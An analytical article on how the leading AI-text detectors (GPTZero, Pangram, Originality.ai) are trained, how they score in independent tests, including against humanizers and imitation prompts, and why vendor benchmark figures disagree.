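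Adam and colleagues tested whether the Mixed class improved accuracy. They trained one network with it, another that treated every mixed document as AI, and a third that labeled each mixed document as human or AI depending on which had written more of its sentences. All three did about equally well on documents that were wholly human or wholly AI, so the Mixed class doesn't explain GPTZero's accuracy on those. The network with the Mixed class did better when the test included mixed documents.

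Data cleaning probably has more to do with that. In one collection of scientific papers, Adam and colleagues found a human sample entirely in lower case, with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI sample had normal capitals and spacing. If that pattern runs through the collection, a classifier could do well on it by checking for capital letters, but it would then tend to label properly typed human papers as AI. Pangram addresses this problem with its mirrors, which make the AI text resemble the human text. GPTZero looks for such differences using statistical methods and by reading samples.

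GPTZero also learns about its errors from users, who can dispute a result. The company groups disputed documents by similarity to see which kinds of writing cause trouble, and collects more writing of those kinds for training. Users can also dispute correct verdicts, so it makes sense to treat disputes as hints about what to collect, not as reliable labels. Adam and colleagues don't describe anything like Pangram's search through millions of human texts, though GPTZero may do something similar without publishing it.

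A last step adjusts the network's output, changing low-confidence AI and Mixed verdicts to Human. Adam and colleagues do this because most users never set their own threshold and a false accusation can do serious harm. On 27,000 texts, the adjustment reduced the average gap between the detector's confidence and its actual accuracy from 0.074 to 0.070. That is a tiny gain, so the main effect is presumably that the detector produces fewer false positives but misses some AI texts that the network flagged with low confidence.

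### Training on disguised text

Emi and Spero's original mirrors were plain model output, but many users reword AI text before they submit it. Text reworded by DIPPER, a model researchers built to paraphrase whole paragraphs, often evaded GPTZero at first. GPTZero now runs some of its AI training texts through DIPPER and a similar program, and still labels the results as AI. It also has language models reword texts and translate them through up to four languages in turn, and it adds a limited number of texts from commercial humanizers.

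In the most demanding version, GPTZero attacks its own network. A program finds the words that contribute most to an AI verdict and replaces them with alternatives that still read fluently, until the AI score drops. GPTZero then trains the network on the altered texts. An outsider could not easily copy this attack, because it requires access to the network's internals.

Training on disguised text can make a detector worse at judging ordinary text, as Adam and colleagues acknowledge. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) independently measured this effect in a research detector trained on DIPPER's paraphrases. When the AI texts came from GPT-4o, adding a small amount of paraphrased training data raised accuracy on unaltered text from 98.1% to 98.6%, but a larger amount lowered it to 96.4%. When they came from Claude, accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.9%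 with the smaller amount and to 96.1% with the larger. The smaller amount did make the detector better at recognizing paraphrases by GPT-5.1, which were not in its training data. A vendor therefore has to choose how much disguised text to include, and GPTZero changes the proportions between releases.

### Does GPTZero still use perplexity?

Epoch AI described the May 11, 2026 version of GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness. That version dates from three months after Adam and colleagues described a trained network. GPTZero's current technology page for version 5.0 describes "an end-to-end deep learning approach" and mentions neither measure. "End-to-end" normally means that a network works directly from the text, without statistics chosen beforehand.

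Epoch AI's description of GPTZero is almost certainly out of date. This doesn't affect the error rates Epoch AI reported, because it only recorded GPTZero's verdicts. But the description could mislead readers about why GPTZero succeeds or fails, since the known weaknesses of perplexity-based detection, such as flagging the US Constitution as AI-written, don't necessarily apply to the current product.

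GPTZero's own marketing may have contributed to the confusion. Another page lists perplexity and burstiness among the most common things that AI detectors look for, then says that GPTZero's own model uses "hundreds of factors". A reader could easily conclude that the two measures are among them. Pangram has always presented itself as an alternative to perplexity, but its *AI detection for ML & data teams* also offers customers a way to "visualize 'burstiness'" across a document, so the word's appearance on a sales page is poor evidence of how a detector works.

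GPTZero keeps its architecture secret, so perplexity could still be one input among many, and "hundreds of factors" is an odd way to describe a network that reads the text directly. But nothing in Adam and colleagues' account of the detector suggests that it calculates perplexity, and a network trained on millions of examples would not depend on it as the first GPTZero did.

### Why training alone is not enough

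Old trained classifiers can be very inaccurate. Masrour and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-2 detector is built on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. Jabarian and Imas found that an open RoBERTa detector wrongly flagged as much as 78% of human text in some genres. Like Pangram, this detector is a neural network trained on labeled text, but it learned from the output of a model that almost nobody uses any more.

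Adam and colleagues say that GPTZero can also do poorly on text from older, weaker models such as GPT-2. This matters little to a teacher in 2026, but it suggests that even a good detector learns how particular generations of models write and has no general test for whether a machine wrote a text.

A classifier trained on narrow data can do badly on new texts, even when they seem similar to the old ones. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested a random forest, a simpler kind of trained classifier that combines many decision trees, on two collections of answers to questions. When the training and test texts both came from a collection called HC3, its AUROC was 0.977. When it was trained on the other collection, ELI5, and tested on HC3, its AUROC was 0.634. The average score of the AI texts fell from 0.82 to 0.29, so a threshold of 0.5 would probably have missed most of them. A large neural network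 should handle such a change better, but a high score on familiar data wouldn't prove that it does. Adam and colleagues note that in their own field, detectors with similar scores on familiar text can differ greatly on unfamiliar text.

Broad training data helps because language models write in similar ways. Emi and Spero tested their 2024 classifier on seven open models whose output wasn't in its training data, and it caught more than 99.6% of each model's text at a false positive rate of 1%. Pangram says that new models tend to write much like their predecessors. When they do, a detector can recognize text from a model that didn't exist when the detector was trained.

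*GPTZero detects GPT-5 even better in our August update* (Napier, 2025) reports that GPTZero caught 95% of GPT-5's texts before training on any of them, with a false positive rate below 1%. Training on GPT-5 texts raised the detection rate to over 97%. The gain from an earlier 2025 update was much larger. That update added training texts from several newer models, including OpenAI's o3, and improved the detection rate on one reasoning model by more than 40%. GPTZero still missed about 10% of o3's texts after the update, at a false positive rate of 1%.

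Pangram has had the same trouble. When it released version 3.3 in May 2026, it told customers that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human for the previous few weeks. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the update improved detection of text from Claude 4.7 and GPT-5.4 and later. Pangram advertises retraining "within days" of a new model's release, which is hard to reconcile with missing text for weeks. Neither company can train on a model's output before it has access to the model, so a detector is likely to be weakest just after a major model release.

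Pangram retrained its detector again in July. Version 4 misses 0.34% of AI texts and wrongly flags 0.0041% of human ones, according to *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026). In *Pangram 4*, Utomo (2026), who works for the AI-writing company eesel, compares these figures with those for version 3.3.2, which missed about 2% of English AI texts. The miss rate fell most for Google's Gemini models, from 5.1% to 0.5%. These are Pangram's own measurements. Version 4 also has a new design, so fresh training data may account for only part of the gain.

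### What the companies keep secret

Pangram has published enough of its method for a competitor to try the same approach, but not enough for anyone to reproduce the product. Emi and Spero released their benchmark texts and listed the kinds of human writing in their pool, but did not release the training set. Masrour and colleagues named Mistral NeMo as their starting point in January 2025. Utomo notes that the company says only that it used an open language model for Pangram 4, without giving the model's name or size. In March 2026 Pangram released versions of its detector based on EditLens that outsiders can download and examine, but these are separate from the model that customers pay for.

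GPTZero discloses less about its detector. Adam and colleagues state that the architecture and training settings are proprietary, and they withhold most of the prompts used to generate the AI texts and the proportions of paraphrased text in the training set. Their paper explains what kind of system GPTZero is and which problems its engineers worry about, but not how much each part contributes to the result.

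Vendors have a good reason to keep the network secret, because anyone with a copy could run GPTZero's attack on it and sell the altered texts as undetectable. Keeping the training data private is harder to defend, since a detector may do well on a test simply because it trained on the same texts. When Emi and Spero tested their competitors' detectors, they didn't know what those detectors had trained on and suspected that it included the standard public collections, so they copied some of their test documents by hand from news sites and other web pages.

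## How accurate are the leading detectors in independent tests?

Outside testers can measure a detector's accuracy without access to the vendor's training data or network, by running texts of known authorship through it and counting the errors. In most tests from 2025 and 2026, the leading detectors rarely flagged wholly human writing and caught nearly all AI text that came from a simple prompt. Weak detectors do much worse on texts like these. But even the leading ones miss far more AI text when a model imitates a particular author or rewrites a human's material.

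### The Chicago test

Jabarian and Imas, of the University of Chicago's business school, published the most detailed comparison in September 2025 and declare no conflicts of interest. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumé passages and 100 restaurant reviews. They generated the matching AI passages by giving a topic and a word count and asking for clear, human-like writing.

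They tested three commercial detectors and the old open RoBERTa detector. These are the error rates at a threshold of 0.5:

| Detector | Human text flagged | GPT-4.1 text missed | Claude Opus 4 text missed | Claude Sonnet 4 text missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
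| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

RoBERTa misses little AI text only because it labels almost everything AI. Among the commercial products, GPTZero wrongly flagged 14 of the 1,992 human passages, Originality.ai about two and Pangram none. A detector that wrongly flags 0.15% of human text in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on a sample that size, so the test can't separate Pangram from Originality.ai on human text. It does suggest that GPTZero was somewhat worse than both. GPTZero missed slightly less AI text than Pangram, 1.4% on average against 1.9%.

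Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* puts Pangram's miss rate in the same experiment between 2% and 4%, but the results match that range only at the strictest threshold, 0.9.

Half of the human passages come from old novels on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and the rest come from other public collections. Any vendor could have trained its detector on them, and few customers need to check nineteenth-century novels. The AI passages are also fairly easy to detect, because the models had no writing samples to imitate and no human draft to work from.

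### Very short passages

Jabarian and Imas scored passages of under 50 words separately, using about 160 written by humans and about 160 from each model. They left out Originality.ai, which rejected some of these passages as too short. GPTZero flagged about 3% of the short human reviews, and Pangram about 2%.

The detectors differed more on AI text. GPTZero missed 12% of Claude Opus 4's short Amazon reviews, 10% of its blog passages and 17% of its restaurant reviews. Pangram missed 1.5% of the Amazon reviews and none of the blog passages or restaurant reviews. Both missed a larger share of the model's short news passages, 44% for GPTZero and 22% for Pangram, but the percentages imply that there were only nine of these passages, so GPTZero missed four and Pangram two.

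Many of these passages must have been shorter than GPTZero's 250-character minimum. The results are a good reason to respect that limit, but they provide little evidence of how well GPTZero works on essays. Some of the AI passages may also be unrealistic. In one of the short examples that Jabarian and Imas print, Claude Sonnet 4 declines to write a joke about people with dwarfism and offers other wordplay instead.

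### After a humanizer

Jabarian and Imas then ran every AI passage through StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer, and tested the detectors on the rewritten passages. GPTZero missed at least half the passages in 18 of the 24 combinations of genre and model. Its miss rate ranged from 26% on Gemini's résumés to 77% on Claude Opus 4's novel excerpts. Originality.ai missed between 2% and 21%. Pangram never missed more than 5% and caught every humanized novel excerpt and résumé.

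Originality.ai's figures need some caution. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's unaltered passages, yet here it missed no more than 5% of that model's humanized passages in any genre. A humanizer is unlikely to have made AI text so much easier to detect, so Jabarian and Imas presumably used thresholds fitted to their own data. That would make the detectors look more accurate than a customer using a default setting would find them.

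The GPTZero result is from 2025, and the company now includes some humanized text in its training data. The result is strong evidence that GPTZero was easy to fool at the time, but it doesn't show how well the current version would detect StealthGPT's output.

### Thresholds fitted to the test

Jabarian and Imas also calculated a favorable threshold for each detector. They chose the threshold *τ* that gives the highest value of Youden's *J*:

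*J*(*τ*) = recall(*τ*) − FPR(*τ*)

If a threshold of 0.3 catches 99% of AI texts and flags 3% of human ones, *J* is 0.96. If a threshold of 0.6 catches 98% and flags 1%, *J* is 0.97, so the method selects 0.6.

This treats one percentage point of false accusations as just as bad as one percentage point of missed AI text, which few schools would accept. Jabarian and Imas also used the correct answers to choose a separate threshold for each genre, then measured the error rates on the same passages. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. Thresholds chosen this way might not work as well on new texts, so the usual safeguard is to choose the threshold on one set of texts and measure errors on another.

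Fitting helped Originality.ai most, cutting its miss rate on Claude Opus 4's text from 37% overall to at most 4.4% in any genre. But its false positive rate rose to as much as 2.2%, on restaurant reviews. GPTZero's highest false positive rate was 2.4%, on Amazon reviews, and Pangram's was 0.75%.

### Policy caps

A policy cap sets the highest false positive rate that an institution will tolerate, instead of weighting false positive and false negative rates equally as Youden's index does. It also allows detectors to be compared at the same false positive rate, such as 0.5%, even though a score of 0.7 can mean different things on different products.

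Jabarian and Imas tried several caps. The table gives the lowest and highest miss rates across the four language models.

| Detector | Cap of 0.01% | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 7.5% to 51% | 0.8% to 23% | 0.4% to 14% |
| Pangram | 1.0% to 2.1% | 0.1% to 0.4% | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| RoBERTa | 100% | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero missed all the AI text when its false positive rate was capped at 0.5%, but almost none when the cap was 1%. This large difference comes from only 14 human passages, which GPTZero scored as high as the AI passages. No threshold could clear them without also clearing all the AI text, so GPTZero could flag either all 14 or none. The 0.5% cap allows nine false positives, and the 1% cap allows 19. With five fewer false positives, GPTZero would have met the stricter cap and still caught nearly all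 the AI text.

GPTZero's objection about the API field also matters because the sharp drop at 0.5% might disappear if the right field gives more finely graded scores. When GPTZero rescored the data, it found an accuracy of 99.5% for its own detector and 99.1% for Pangram.

The sample of 1,992 human passages is too small to test the strictest cap, a false positive rate of 0.01%. One false flag in that sample gives a rate of 0.05%, five times the cap, and Pangram and Originality.ai each had about one. An institution would need tens of thousands of human texts to check whether a detector met the cap.

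Even so, policy caps are the most useful idea in the study, because an institution must decide how many false accusations it will tolerate before seeing which product performs best. Jabarian and Imas conclude that only Pangram meets a cap of 0.5% without missing much more AI text. Their data support this for the 2025 versions, subject to the reservation about GPTZero's scores. Pangram was also the cheapest, at about 2.3 cents per AI passage caught, compared with 4.2 cents for Originality.ai and 5.7 cents for GPTZero.

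### Epoch AI's test of imitations

Epoch AI's June 2026 test was harder and used newer models. It included 495 human passages of about 500 words each, all written before 2022. They came from 99 authors, divided equally among bloggers, fiction writers and scientists.

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote two passages per author, one imitating the author and one from a basic prompt. The model chose the subject of the imitation, and the basic prompt then asked for a piece on the same subject, such as a short story about a lost dog. Because each pair shares a model and a subject, the difference in miss rates should come mainly from the imitation.

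Epoch AI removed titles and headings because they might have revealed which text was AI-written. GPT-5.5 tended to write about one and a half times the requested length, so the testers cut its passages short at the end of a sentence. They also removed the last sentences of other passages so that an abrupt ending would not identify GPT-5.5.

Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 human-written passages as AI. Sixteen of these were fiction, almost 10% of the fiction passages tested. GPTZero and Pangram flagged none of the 495 human-written passages, but their actual false positive rates could still be as high as about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because passages by the same author are not fully independent.

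All three detectors caught at least 295 of the 297 plain passages. They missed many more of the imitations:

| Detector | Fiction missed (of 99) | Blogs missed (of 99) | Science missed (of 99) | All imitations missed (of 297) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1 | 4 | 25 | 30 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 2 | 6 | 24 | 32 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 5 | 19 | 29 | 53 (18%) |

Most of the misses were on scientific writing. Without it, Pangram's miss rate would be 2.5% and GPTZero's 4%, while Originality.ai's would still be 12%. Pangram and GPTZero had the most trouble with Gemini's scientific imitations, of which Pangram missed 16 of 33 and GPTZero missed 12. Originality.ai had the most trouble with GPT-5.5's, missing 13 of 33.

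Epoch AI did not investigate why AI-written scientific prose is so hard to detect. One possible reason is that scientific prose follows strict conventions, which leave less room for a model's usual style to show. Imitation must also matter, because the detectors caught nearly all the scientific passages written from plain prompts.

The difference between 30 misses and 32 is far too small to rank Pangram above GPTZero. Counting "Mixed" verdicts as detections would reduce GPTZero's miss rate on imitations from 10.8% to 8.8%, a smaller change than Pangram's. The test covers only one way of evading detection, and all the passages are about the same length.

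### Seven detectors compared

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (May 2026) ranks seven detectors to find which were reliable enough to use in another experiment. The researchers tested them on human texts in five genres and on continuations of those texts by eight fairly small open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

| Detector | Kind | Accuracy |
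|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Commercial | 98.2% |
| GPTZero | Commercial | 90.9% |
| ImBD | Open | 89.7% |
| Originality.ai | Commercial | 89.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Open | 87.5% |
| Binoculars | Open | 81.5% |
| RAIDAR | Open | 54.2% |

Pangram clearly leads, but whether GPTZero or Originality.ai comes second depends on how the genres are weighted. Judging by the averages, scientific abstracts made up only one of 33 combinations of genre and model, so they barely affected the overall score. On those abstracts, Pangram and GPTZero were right only 60% of the time and Originality.ai 80%, though these figures are so round that there were probably very few texts. If all five genres counted equally, Pangram would score 91.5%, Originality.ai 88.0% and GPTZero 85.5%.

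RAIDAR, a free research tool, has a language model rewrite the text, then judges authorship from how much the wording changes. It was barely better than guessing. ImBD, another free research tool, did about as well as two of the paid products, so paying for a detector does not guarantee a better one. The good results for Pangram and GPTZero can't be extended to the many products that independent testers leave out. Jabarian and Imas, for example, list ZeroGPT's interface in their appendix but report no error rates for it.

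Originality.ai's results also differ from test to test, even in which kind of error is more common. In 2025 its "Turbo" model flagged almost no human text but missed more than a third of the text by Claude Opus 4. In Epoch AI's test, Turbo 3.0.2 caught 296 of 297 plain AI passages but flagged almost 10% of human fiction. In the seven-detector ranking, Originality.ai likewise caught a lot of AI text but raised more false flags. The company may have changed the model or its threshold between the tests. The kind of fiction may also matter, since old novels are easy to find online and may have been in the training data.

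### Tests on private essays and suspicious websites

The admissions essays that Isley and colleagues used are private, so vendors are unlikely to have trained on them. Before ChatGPT, an average of 0.8% of applicants had at least one essay that GPTZero labeled "AI" with high confidence, and 0.3% had at least one that Pangram labeled "AI". The rates per essay were lower. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its API, but that access could hardly have influenced results on essays from before ChatGPT. These results are some of the best evidence that the low false positive rates extend beyond professional writers.

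In *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) used a detector to measure how often AI search engines cite AI-written pages. They first tested GPTZero and Pangram on 200 human texts from a public benchmark and 200 AI texts, and both detectors classified every text correctly.

They then gave both detectors, which had just scored 100% on a clean benchmark, 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text. Pangram left 31% of the articles unflagged and GPTZero 30%. Nobody outside those sites knows who wrote each article, so these are miss rates only if AI wrote them all. Both detectors flagged 63 articles, neither flagged 23, and they disagreed on the other 19. Unless some of those 19 articles mix human and AI writing, one detector was wrong about each, so at least 19 of the 210 verdicts (9%) were errors.

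### How people compare

Some people can detect AI text about as well as good software. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer had people judge whether each of 300 nonfiction articles was written by AI. The majority vote of five readers who often used language models for their own writing was wrong about only one article. The group did better than most of the detectors in the study, even on paraphrased and humanized text.

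GPTZero objects that the study tested a January 2025 version of its detector without naming the version in the paper, but this doesn't affect the human readers' results. The main drawback of using expert readers is that few institutions could have five of them read every submission.

Experience reading essays may not be enough to recognize AI writing. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate how likely it was that AI had written each of 100 essays. Their AUROC was 0.70, well above chance but far below the detectors' scores in other tests. One officer gave almost every essay the same rating. The researchers didn't know who had written the essays and used GPTZero's verdicts as the correct answers. The 0.70 therefore measures how well the officers agreed with GPTZero, but GPTZero's errors on such essays are probably too rare to explain much of the gap between the officers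 and the detectors.

### Newer models

All the language models in the Chicago and Epoch AI tests now have successors. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) studied what happens when models change, using 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model reduced a pre-ChatGPT abstract from the journal PNAS to a list of key points, then wrote a new abstract from the list.

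They sent 400 of these rewrites per model to Pangram 3.3.2, along with 5,000 original abstracts. It flagged one original, a false positive rate of 0.02%. The share of rewrites it labeled "fully human-written" ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in August. This share also varied by subject, from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences. "AI-assisted" verdicts counted as detections, and the miss rates would be the same or higher if they hadn't.

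The same version of Pangram detected all 99 of Epoch AI's plainly prompted scientific passages. The abstracts were shorter, at most about 250 words, and the models wrote them from a human author's points. For a journal editor, the abstract test is probably more realistic than one that starts from a bare topic, because scientists who use AI often start from their own material.

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to test how much the training examples matter. They set the thresholds so that each detector flagged 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on one model's rewrites typically caught 99.9% of that model's other rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier models still caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 models that had predecessors in the study. They caught only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary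 differed most from that of their predecessors.

Lack of training data may therefore explain much of Pangram's trouble with Muse-Glimmer, which came out after Pangram 3.3.2. It can't explain all of the misses, because Pangram also missed many rewrites by older models, and its miss rate had no clear relationship with a model's release date. GPT-5 was the easiest model for Pangram to detect, perhaps because the company had plenty of time to train on its output.

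When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 of their specialized detectors together and treated an abstract as AI-written if any one of them flagged it, they caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 12% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The four free detectors they tested without further training, including Binoculars, missed more than two-thirds of each model's rewrites.

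Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on September 30, 2026. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested its successor, version 4.1, on texts from 24 public benchmarks. Version 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687 human texts in English and caught 97% of the fully AI-generated ones. The test is not independent, because one of the researchers, Bradley Emi, co-founded Pangram. The team also left out human texts whose authorship it doubted, and did not score Pangram on human drafts that AI had edited, because Pangram and the benchmarks define such texts differently. Leaving out the edited drafts matters because Pangram flagged 64% of lightly edited human abstracts, and GPTZero 38%, in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026).

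Desai and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether general-purpose language models could do the same job from a simple prompt. Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% of the AI texts, and it flagged one human text. To check whether the models had memorized the benchmarks, the team tested them on 200 stories from after their training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than on the older fiction. The models can also quote the passages that led to their verdict. GPT-6.1 Sol, which performed about as well, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 at Pangram's standard API price.

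Some chatbots have become much better at telling whether AI wrote a text. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who had written the prose only 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time. The choice of model still matters a lot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a current open model, wrongly labeled about 14% of the fully human texts in that sample as AI-written.

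## Why do published accuracy figures disagree?

Two companies can test the same detectors and each find that its own is best without fabricating results, because the outcome depends on which texts they choose, which version of each product they run, and what they count as an error. The leading products are often only a point or two apart, so a small change in any of these choices can reverse the ranking.

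### One set of passages, two rankings

Jabarian and Imas ranked Pangram first in their 2025 study of 1,992 human-written and 7,968 AI-generated passages. GPTZero later ran a newer version of its detector on the same passages and reported an accuracy of 99.5%, compared with 99.1% for Pangram.

Jabarian and Imas did not report overall accuracy, but it can be worked out from their error rates at a threshold of 0.5:

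| Detector and scoring | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, original study | 14 | about 109 | 98.8% |
| GPTZero, its own rescoring | 1 | 52 | 99.5% |
| Pangram, original study | 0 | about 153 | 98.5% |
| Pangram, GPTZero's rescoring | 1 | 85 | 99.1% |

In the original comparison, GPTZero was already slightly ahead on plain accuracy, but Pangram won on other measures, above all false positives. Part of the reversal therefore comes from switching the measure to accuracy. The most important real change is that GPTZero's false positives fell from 14 to one.

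GPTZero blames its original result on the researchers' choice of output field. Its API returns several numbers for each document, and Jabarian and Imas used `average_generated_prob`, the average of the sentences' AI probabilities. GPTZero says they should have used `class_probabilities`, which apply to the document as a whole. For example, if six sentences in a ten-sentence human essay score 0.9 and the other four score 0.1, the average is 0.58. A threshold of 0.5 would then flag the essay, even if the network gives the whole document only a 5% chance of being AI.

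GPTZero is right that this average is a poor score for a document. GPTZero's *How do I use and interpret the results from your API?* also directs users to the class probabilities. But the company last updated that page on September 11, 2025, about two weeks after the study came out, so we can't tell from it what guidance the researchers had.

The choice of output field probably explains less of the change than GPTZero implies. Only about two of the 9,960 passages scored between 0.1 and 0.9, so nearly all the sentences in almost every passage must have scored alike, and averaging them can't have blurred many results. The document's label could still differ from the average in a few cases, because GPTZero changes some low-confidence AI verdicts to Human at the last step, which may explain some of the 14 false flags.

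The newer model more likely caused most of the drop in misses. It dates from December 2025, so GPTZero had had months to train on text from the four language models in the study. GPTZero did not publish results for the old model with the new field, so nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed. The original API responses might show this, if the logs in Jabarian and Imas's replication package contain both fields.

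GPTZero also seems to have compared its new model with its rivals' old results. GPTZero's figures for Originality.ai, a recall of 81.3% and two false flags, match those in the 2025 study at a threshold of 0.5. For Pangram, GPTZero used the labels that the API returned when the researchers collected their data. Pangram's misses fell from 153 to 85, probably because GPTZero counted the label "Possibly AI" as a detection, which works like a lower threshold.

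The Originality.ai figures are also inconsistent. According to a footnote, only 6,879 of the 9,960 predictions went through, but the error counts and percentages imply that about 9,100 did.

### Each vendor wins its own benchmark

In Pangram's 2024 benchmark, Emi and Spero tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 1,976 documents of ten kinds, including AI texts from eight language models. Pangram was 99% accurate, and the other two were below 95%. GPTZero missed 10% of the AI texts, while Originality.ai flagged 9% of the human texts as AI.

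Pangram's false positive rate was a third of GPTZero's and its miss rate was a seventh, so the results don't support the abstract's claim of "over 38 times lower error rates" when Pangram is compared with GPTZero.

GPTZero's 2026 benchmark has 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts of each of four kinds. Adam and Cui report these accuracies:

| Kind of text | GPTZero 4.3b | Pangram 3.2 | Originality.ai lite-102 |
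|---|---|---|---|
| Academic peer reviews | 99.85% | 98.75% | 96.50% |
| Creative writing | 99.80% | 99.24% | 95.85% |
| Essays | 100% | 99.85% | 99.55% |
| Product reviews | 99.40% | 93.28% | 90.45% |
| **Average** | **99.76%** | **97.78%** | **95.59%** |

About three-quarters of GPTZero's lead over Pangram comes from product reviews. Without them, GPTZero would average 99.9% and Pangram 99.3%. On essays, which matter most to teachers, the two detectors differ by three texts out of 2,000. Their average false positive rates, 0.08% and 0.10%, amount to three and four false flags among 4,000 human texts, a difference too small to be meaningful.

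Pangram published another comparison in 2025, after the release of GPT-5. It put its own detection rates for various language models beside the rates GPTZero had published for itself, and Pangram had the higher rate on all ten models for which both companies had figures. Pangram acknowledges that the two companies used different documents, so the difference could come from the texts.

The same page describes a test of both detectors on 11 documents that GPT-5 wrote within hours of its release. Pangram scored every one at 99% or more, while GPTZero's highest score was 29%. Yet GPTZero reported catching 95% of GPT-5's texts before training on any of them. If it had caught Pangram's documents at that rate, the chance of it missing all 11 would have been far below one in a trillion. The two companies must have used very different prompts, versions or scoring methods.

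### Missing human texts in a humanizer test

Adam and Cui also tested the detectors on 1,000 AI texts that had been through paraphrasing tools and humanizers. Thomas and Adam, in *How Does GPTZero Compare to Pangram v3.2?*, give results for an older version of Pangram on what they present as the same benchmark:

| Detector | Recall | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero 4.3b | 91.80% | 0.21% | 95.70% |
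| Pangram 3.2 | 68.11% | 0.11% | 83.64% |
| Pangram 3.1 | 49.75% | 0.00% | 49.75% |
| Originality.ai lite-102 | 57.30% | 0.00% | 57.30% |

If *a* is the share of AI texts in a test,

accuracy = *a* × recall + (1 − *a*) × (1 − FPR)

For GPTZero, this gives an *a* of about 0.51, or roughly 950 human texts alongside the 1,000 AI texts. For Originality.ai and Pangram 3.1, accuracy equals recall. Since their FPR is zero and their recall is below 100%, *a* must be 1, so their tests included no human texts and their false positive rates are meaningless. If Originality.ai had scored the same human texts as GPTZero and flagged none of them, its accuracy would have been about 78%.

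Most of Pangram's apparent rise in accuracy from 49.75% to 83.64%, which Thomas and Adam call "a substantial leap", comes from adding human-written texts to the test, which Pangram almost never gets wrong. With those texts included, the older version would have scored about 74%.

The rise in recall is more meaningful if both versions scored the same AI texts, but they may not have. In GPTZero's February 2026 paper, Adam and colleagues reported a recall of 57.3% for Originality.ai on text from nine humanizers. Adam and Cui give the same figure but describe a set from more than 12 humanizers, so GPTZero may have carried the old results over.

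None of this affects GPTZero's own recall of 91.8%. However, Adam and colleagues cite the same list of humanizers for both the training data and the test data, so GPTZero had probably been trained on output from the services in its test, while its rivals may not have been.

### Familiar texts

Removing test documents from the training data, as companies usually do, doesn't make a test neutral. Emi and Spero generated many of their benchmark's AI texts with the same kinds of prompts that they had used for Pangram's training data. GPTZero takes the human texts for its benchmarks from its own large database. In both cases, the company trained its detector on texts very similar to those in the test.

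Pangram's results on the Enron emails show how much training on similar text can help. The detector started with a false positive rate of 0.8% and a miss rate of about 2%. Emi and Spero then held back 1,000 messages and trained it on the rest of the collection, which came from the same company. After that, it made no errors on the 1,000 messages.

Adam and colleagues admit that scores on familiar data are "overly optimistic" and that the lack of standard test sets creates a risk of cherry-picking. But their own choices don't always favor GPTZero. Pangram 3.1 caught only 87% of the AI-written scientific abstracts in their paper's tests, yet the later public benchmark leaves abstracts out of its average, which helps Pangram.

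That paper is also unclear about which AI texts the company tested. The main text describes texts by GPT-5.2 and other recent models, while the appendix describes much older texts, including abstracts by Mistral and peer reviews by ChatGPT. The main text is probably right, since its results for Pangram match those on GPTZero's website. The appendix may be left over from an earlier draft.

### Thresholds and the RAID benchmark

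Pangram missed 13% of the AI product reviews in GPTZero's benchmark, but at most 0.5% of any model's Amazon reviews in one of Jabarian and Imas's tests. The two tests used different language models, prompts, Pangram versions and thresholds. GPTZero used Pangram's normal verdict, while Jabarian and Imas used a threshold they had fitted, which was only 0.0077 for Amazon reviews.

Emi and Spero tried to avoid this problem by setting every detector to a false positive rate of 1%, but GPTZero's exported results contained only labels, so they had no threshold to adjust. They used those labels, which gave GPTZero a false positive rate of 2%, and acknowledged that this made its recall look somewhat better. Adam and colleagues set the free detectors to a 1% false positive rate but used the commercial products' own classifications.

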